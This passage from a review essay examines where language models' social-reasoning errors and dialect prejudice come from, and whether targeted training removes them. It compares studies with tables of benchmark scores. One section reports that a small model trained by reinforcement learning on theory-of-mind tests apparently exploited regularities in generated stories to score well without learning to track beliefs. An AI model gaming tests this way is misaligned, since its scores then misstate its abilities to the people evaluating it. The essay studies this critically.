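The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested include three kinds of transformer. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, RoBERTa processes it in both directions at once, and T5 processes a whole passage and then generates a new one. All three had the same top five adjectives for people who used African American English: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Three of these also appear among the top stereotypes of African Americans that white-majority America expressed in psychologists' surveys in 1933 and 1951. This suggests that the shared stereotypes come from the web text used in training rather than from the design of the networks.

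Llama 2 and Mistral have very similar designs, yet Itzhak and colleagues could tell versions of the two models apart by their biases. This should have been much harder if the design determined the biases.

Developers also often train one model on another's answers, as with the Qwen model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and this may pass on mistakes as well as skills.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, studied how errors change within a model family. They gave mathematics problems to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, had another model sort the mistakes into types, and ranked the types by frequency. They did the same for the 72-billion-parameter version and four Llama models. The table shows how closely the small models' combined ranking matched a large model's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

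| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 0.91 |
| Llama | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.88 |
| Llama | Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.43 |

These figures describe the mix of errors, not their number. A model that makes ten mistakes and one that makes a hundred can have the same ranking of error types, so scaling could still remove most errors of every type. But the result suggests that scaling within a family doesn't remove one type much faster than the others. The team hypothesizes that models in a family inherit tendencies from their shared design, data and tuning. Qwen and Llama are both left-to-right transformers, so the much weaker match between families suggests that data and training matter more than the basic design.

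Knowing a model family's typical errors also helped to correct them. The large Qwen model's average score rose to 59.2% when the prompt included criticisms of the small models' mistakes, compared with 56.3% when it included ordinary worked examples.

Social errors may not follow the same pattern. Within OLMo 2, the smallest model mostly failed on false beliefs and the 13-billion-parameter model mostly failed on true ones, so the main type of error changed with size.

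A model's design may still matter. GPT-type models fail to infer "B is A" from "A is B", but BERT doesn't, so even differences between transformers can affect what a model infers. Hofmann, Itzhak and the CritICL team compared only transformers, so their results can't show what a different kind of network would do. A direct test would train a transformer on the same text as, for example, a recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. If both then treated a character who had seen everything as mistaken, the likely cause would be the text, whereas an error made only by the transformer would probably come from its design.

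On present evidence, unrelated models share many errors, and overlapping training text is the best explanation. Switching to another company's model is therefore a poor remedy. The overlap also suggests that training on different data might help.

### Training that taught shortcuts

Researchers have tried to train social reasoning directly, but this can go wrong. For example, Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question many times, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn a reward more likely. A correct answer earned 1 point, and using the required format earned 0.1.

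They used 900 questions from each of three tests. HiToM covers nested beliefs, FANToM uses conversations, and ExploreToM is a set of false-belief stories whose creators searched for difficult cases. They trained seven models, one on each test and one on each combination of tests. The starting scores below are for the model before this training, using step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Untrained model | After training |
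|---|---|---|
| FANToM, two-option questions | 27.0 | 91.5 (trained on FANToM) |
| HiToM | 44.4 | 82.9 (trained on HiToM) |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 85.1 (trained on ExploreToM) |
| FANToM, listing who knows something | 43.0 | 40.9 to 45.9 (all seven models) |
| OpenToM, a test not used in training | 59.2 | 56.9 to 61.8 (all seven models) |

The model trained only on FANToM learned to answer two-option questions about who believes what, but it got slightly worse at listing who knew the same facts. If it had learned to keep track of who was in the conversation, both scores should have risen. The untrained model scored 27% on the two-option questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the improvement may come from reversing a habitual answer.

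Performance on HiToM was even more suspicious. More deeply nested questions should be harder, and for the untrained model they mostly were. After training on questions nested up to three deep, the model scored 73% on the simplest questions, 78% and 87% on the next two levels, and 94% on the fourth level, which was not in its training data. Another model, trained only on the fourth level, dropped from 66% to 35% on the simplest questions. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models exploited regularities in the computer-generated stories. They do not identify these regularities, but it is hard to see why a model that had learned to track beliefs would do worse on one person's belief than on a chain of four.

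The results apply to one small model and a few thousand examples at most, but they are still a good reason to distrust any improvement that researchers measure only on the test they trained the model on.

Training away dialect prejudice has had mixed results too. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the same ratings it had given to the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the bias shrank for only six of the 12 traits. When it was given both versions together, the bias shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper's introduction and results section are also inconsistent about whether some traits, such as intelligence, improved. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better than training, though the effect varied more. This first published attempt at this kind of training did not solve the problem,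 but a test of one method on one small model is not enough to conclude that training generally fails to remove the prejudice.

### Negotiators that improved at what they practised

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* tested targeted training on actions instead of questions. A Microsoft team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on six negotiation tasks, rewarding it only for the final outcome. The method, SocialRL, first produces a separate model for each task. The team then tested each model on all six tasks, scoring each result from 0 to 1.

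The fourth column below averages the scores of the five models that had each trained on one of the other tasks.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on this task | Trained on another task | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Divide camping supplies | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Agree a price for a second-hand item | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
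| Agree the terms of a job | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Arrange a meeting | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Buy from a seller in a marketplace | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

Training on a task brought a very small model level with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on average. But training on one task brought almost no average benefit on the others. The main exception was the two tasks about price. Training on second-hand items raised the marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on the marketplace raised the second-hand items score from 0.32 to 0.50. Some training lowered scores on other tasks. For example, training on arranging meetings cut the job negotiation score from 0.48 to 0.31.

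The marketplace result does not show that the model overcame the failure in *SocialReasoning-Bench*, where GPT-4.1 won almost nothing for its user. GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 on this adapted version without special training, so the task must have been much easier for the buyer.

Reinforcement learning alone did not work for bargaining over second-hand items, because the untrained model almost never opened with a low offer and so training had no successful examples to reward. The team first had to show the model examples of such bargaining. After training, 78% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, compared with 3% before. A failure that persists under one kind of training may therefore disappear if the model is first given examples of the better behaviour.

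A single model can also learn all six tasks. One trained on each task in turn reached an average of 0.63, but only 0.56 when the order was designed to be bad. The team trained another model on examples that included written guesses about what the other side wanted and would do next. This improved results on every task tested and carried over better to new tasks than training on the actions alone. Better deals correlated with accuracy at predicting the other side's next move, but not with accuracy at inferring its preferences.

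### Gains on unseen tests

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that targeted training can carry over. They wrote 800 difficult multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and indirect remarks, designed so that matching words between the story and the options would not help. A question from the older test ToMBench shows the kind of reasoning they wanted. A robot that has lived underground all its life spins on the spot, and the model has to say what the robot might be imitating. The answer can't be a planet or a dancer, because the robot has never seen either.

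The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 of these questions. The reward also covered the written reasoning. In simplified form, it was

reward = format × (answer + order of steps + quality of steps) × length.

The reasoning should move from noticing social cues to interpreting them, then to working out people's goals, and finally to an answer. Other language models judged whether the reasoning followed this order and whether each step fitted the story. The length score multiplies the other scores, so a correct answer loses most of its score if the reasoning is repetitive or far too long.

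The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six tests that were not used in training. The third column is for a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that the team rewarded only for correct answers in the right format.

| Test | Qwen3 8B | Trained on answers only | Full training | Qwen3 32B, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (SocialIQA) | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
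| What an unaware person will do (SimpleToM) | 61.8 | 94.3 | 96.8 | 76.3 |
| Emotions (EmoBench) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 63.6 |
| Motives (MotiveBench) | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| Nested beliefs (HiToM) | 55.0 | 62.3 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| White lies (TactfulToM) | 46.6 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 55.8 |
| Average | 61.4 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

The average gain of 14 points is large but uneven, and it partly overstates the improvement. Qwen3 8B scored 79.3% on the questions about motives with its reasoning switched off, so more than half of the gain there only restores accuracy that reasoning had reduced. The biggest gain is on SimpleToM, the test with Mary and the mouldy chips, where a model that had learned to assume that characters are ignorant would also do very well. Results for matching stories in which the character does know would show whether the model had learned this shortcut.

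Rewarding the reasoning steps helped less than Social-R1's emphasis on them suggests. Training on answers alone produced 12 of the 14 points gained by the 8-billion-parameter model and about 7 of the 11 gained by the smaller one. Sarangi and Salam also rewarded answers but found no benefit on new tests, so the difference between the two studies probably has more to do with the training questions than with rewarding reasoning steps. Sarangi and Salam's questions included many computer-generated stories about who saw what, while Social-R1's cover six kinds of mental state and were designed by experts to defeat shortcuts. The studies also started from different models, which may explain part of the difference.

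Some evidence suggests that the trained model relied less on one shortcut. DeepSeek-R1 often began discussing the answer options while still collecting facts from the story, whereas the fully trained model seldom mentioned them until the end. The trained model also stayed accurate when Wu and colleagues added irrelevant details to 40 stories. But those details didn't change the right answer, so this is a weaker test than Ullman's alterations, which reverse it. All six unseen tests are also multiple-choice, so the gains may not extend to conversations or negotiations.

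*ZenGen* (2026) applies targeted training to larger models. Its developers diagnose a model's weak points, build training data around them, and combine worked examples, learning from a stronger model and reinforcement learning. The trained models outperformed their base models across five tests of social reasoning, and the 27-billion-parameter version had the best average of all the models compared. But we can't tell from an average over five tests whether training removed any particular failure. The best of 20 existing models scored only 72% on the developers' own test of 3,481 questions.

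The same project also improved models without retraining them. Its software gives a model help, such as a record of each person's mental state or information about social norms, when a question seems to need it. This raised scores in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test.

These results contradict the claim that targeted training always fails. The comparison with Qwen3 32B also shows why a flat scaling curve is weak evidence for that claim. Quadrupling the number of parameters left performance on nested beliefs almost unchanged, at about 55%, while training the smaller model on 700 questions about other situations raised its score to 71%. Gong and colleagues found a large gain from size on the same test, however, so the flat result may depend on the set-up. On white lies, size helped more than training, adding 9 points rather than 4. In the scaling study of psychology experiments, one of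 the five weakest tasks also recovered once the models trained on relevant data.

The case for a deeply built-in failure is strongest for dialect prejudice, which grew with model size, persisted after training on human feedback and mostly persisted after a first attempt at targeted training. But researchers have tried far fewer remedies for it than for errors about false beliefs. Nobody has yet reported training a larger model on varied examples to reduce it, or pretraining one on text that represents the dialect fairly.
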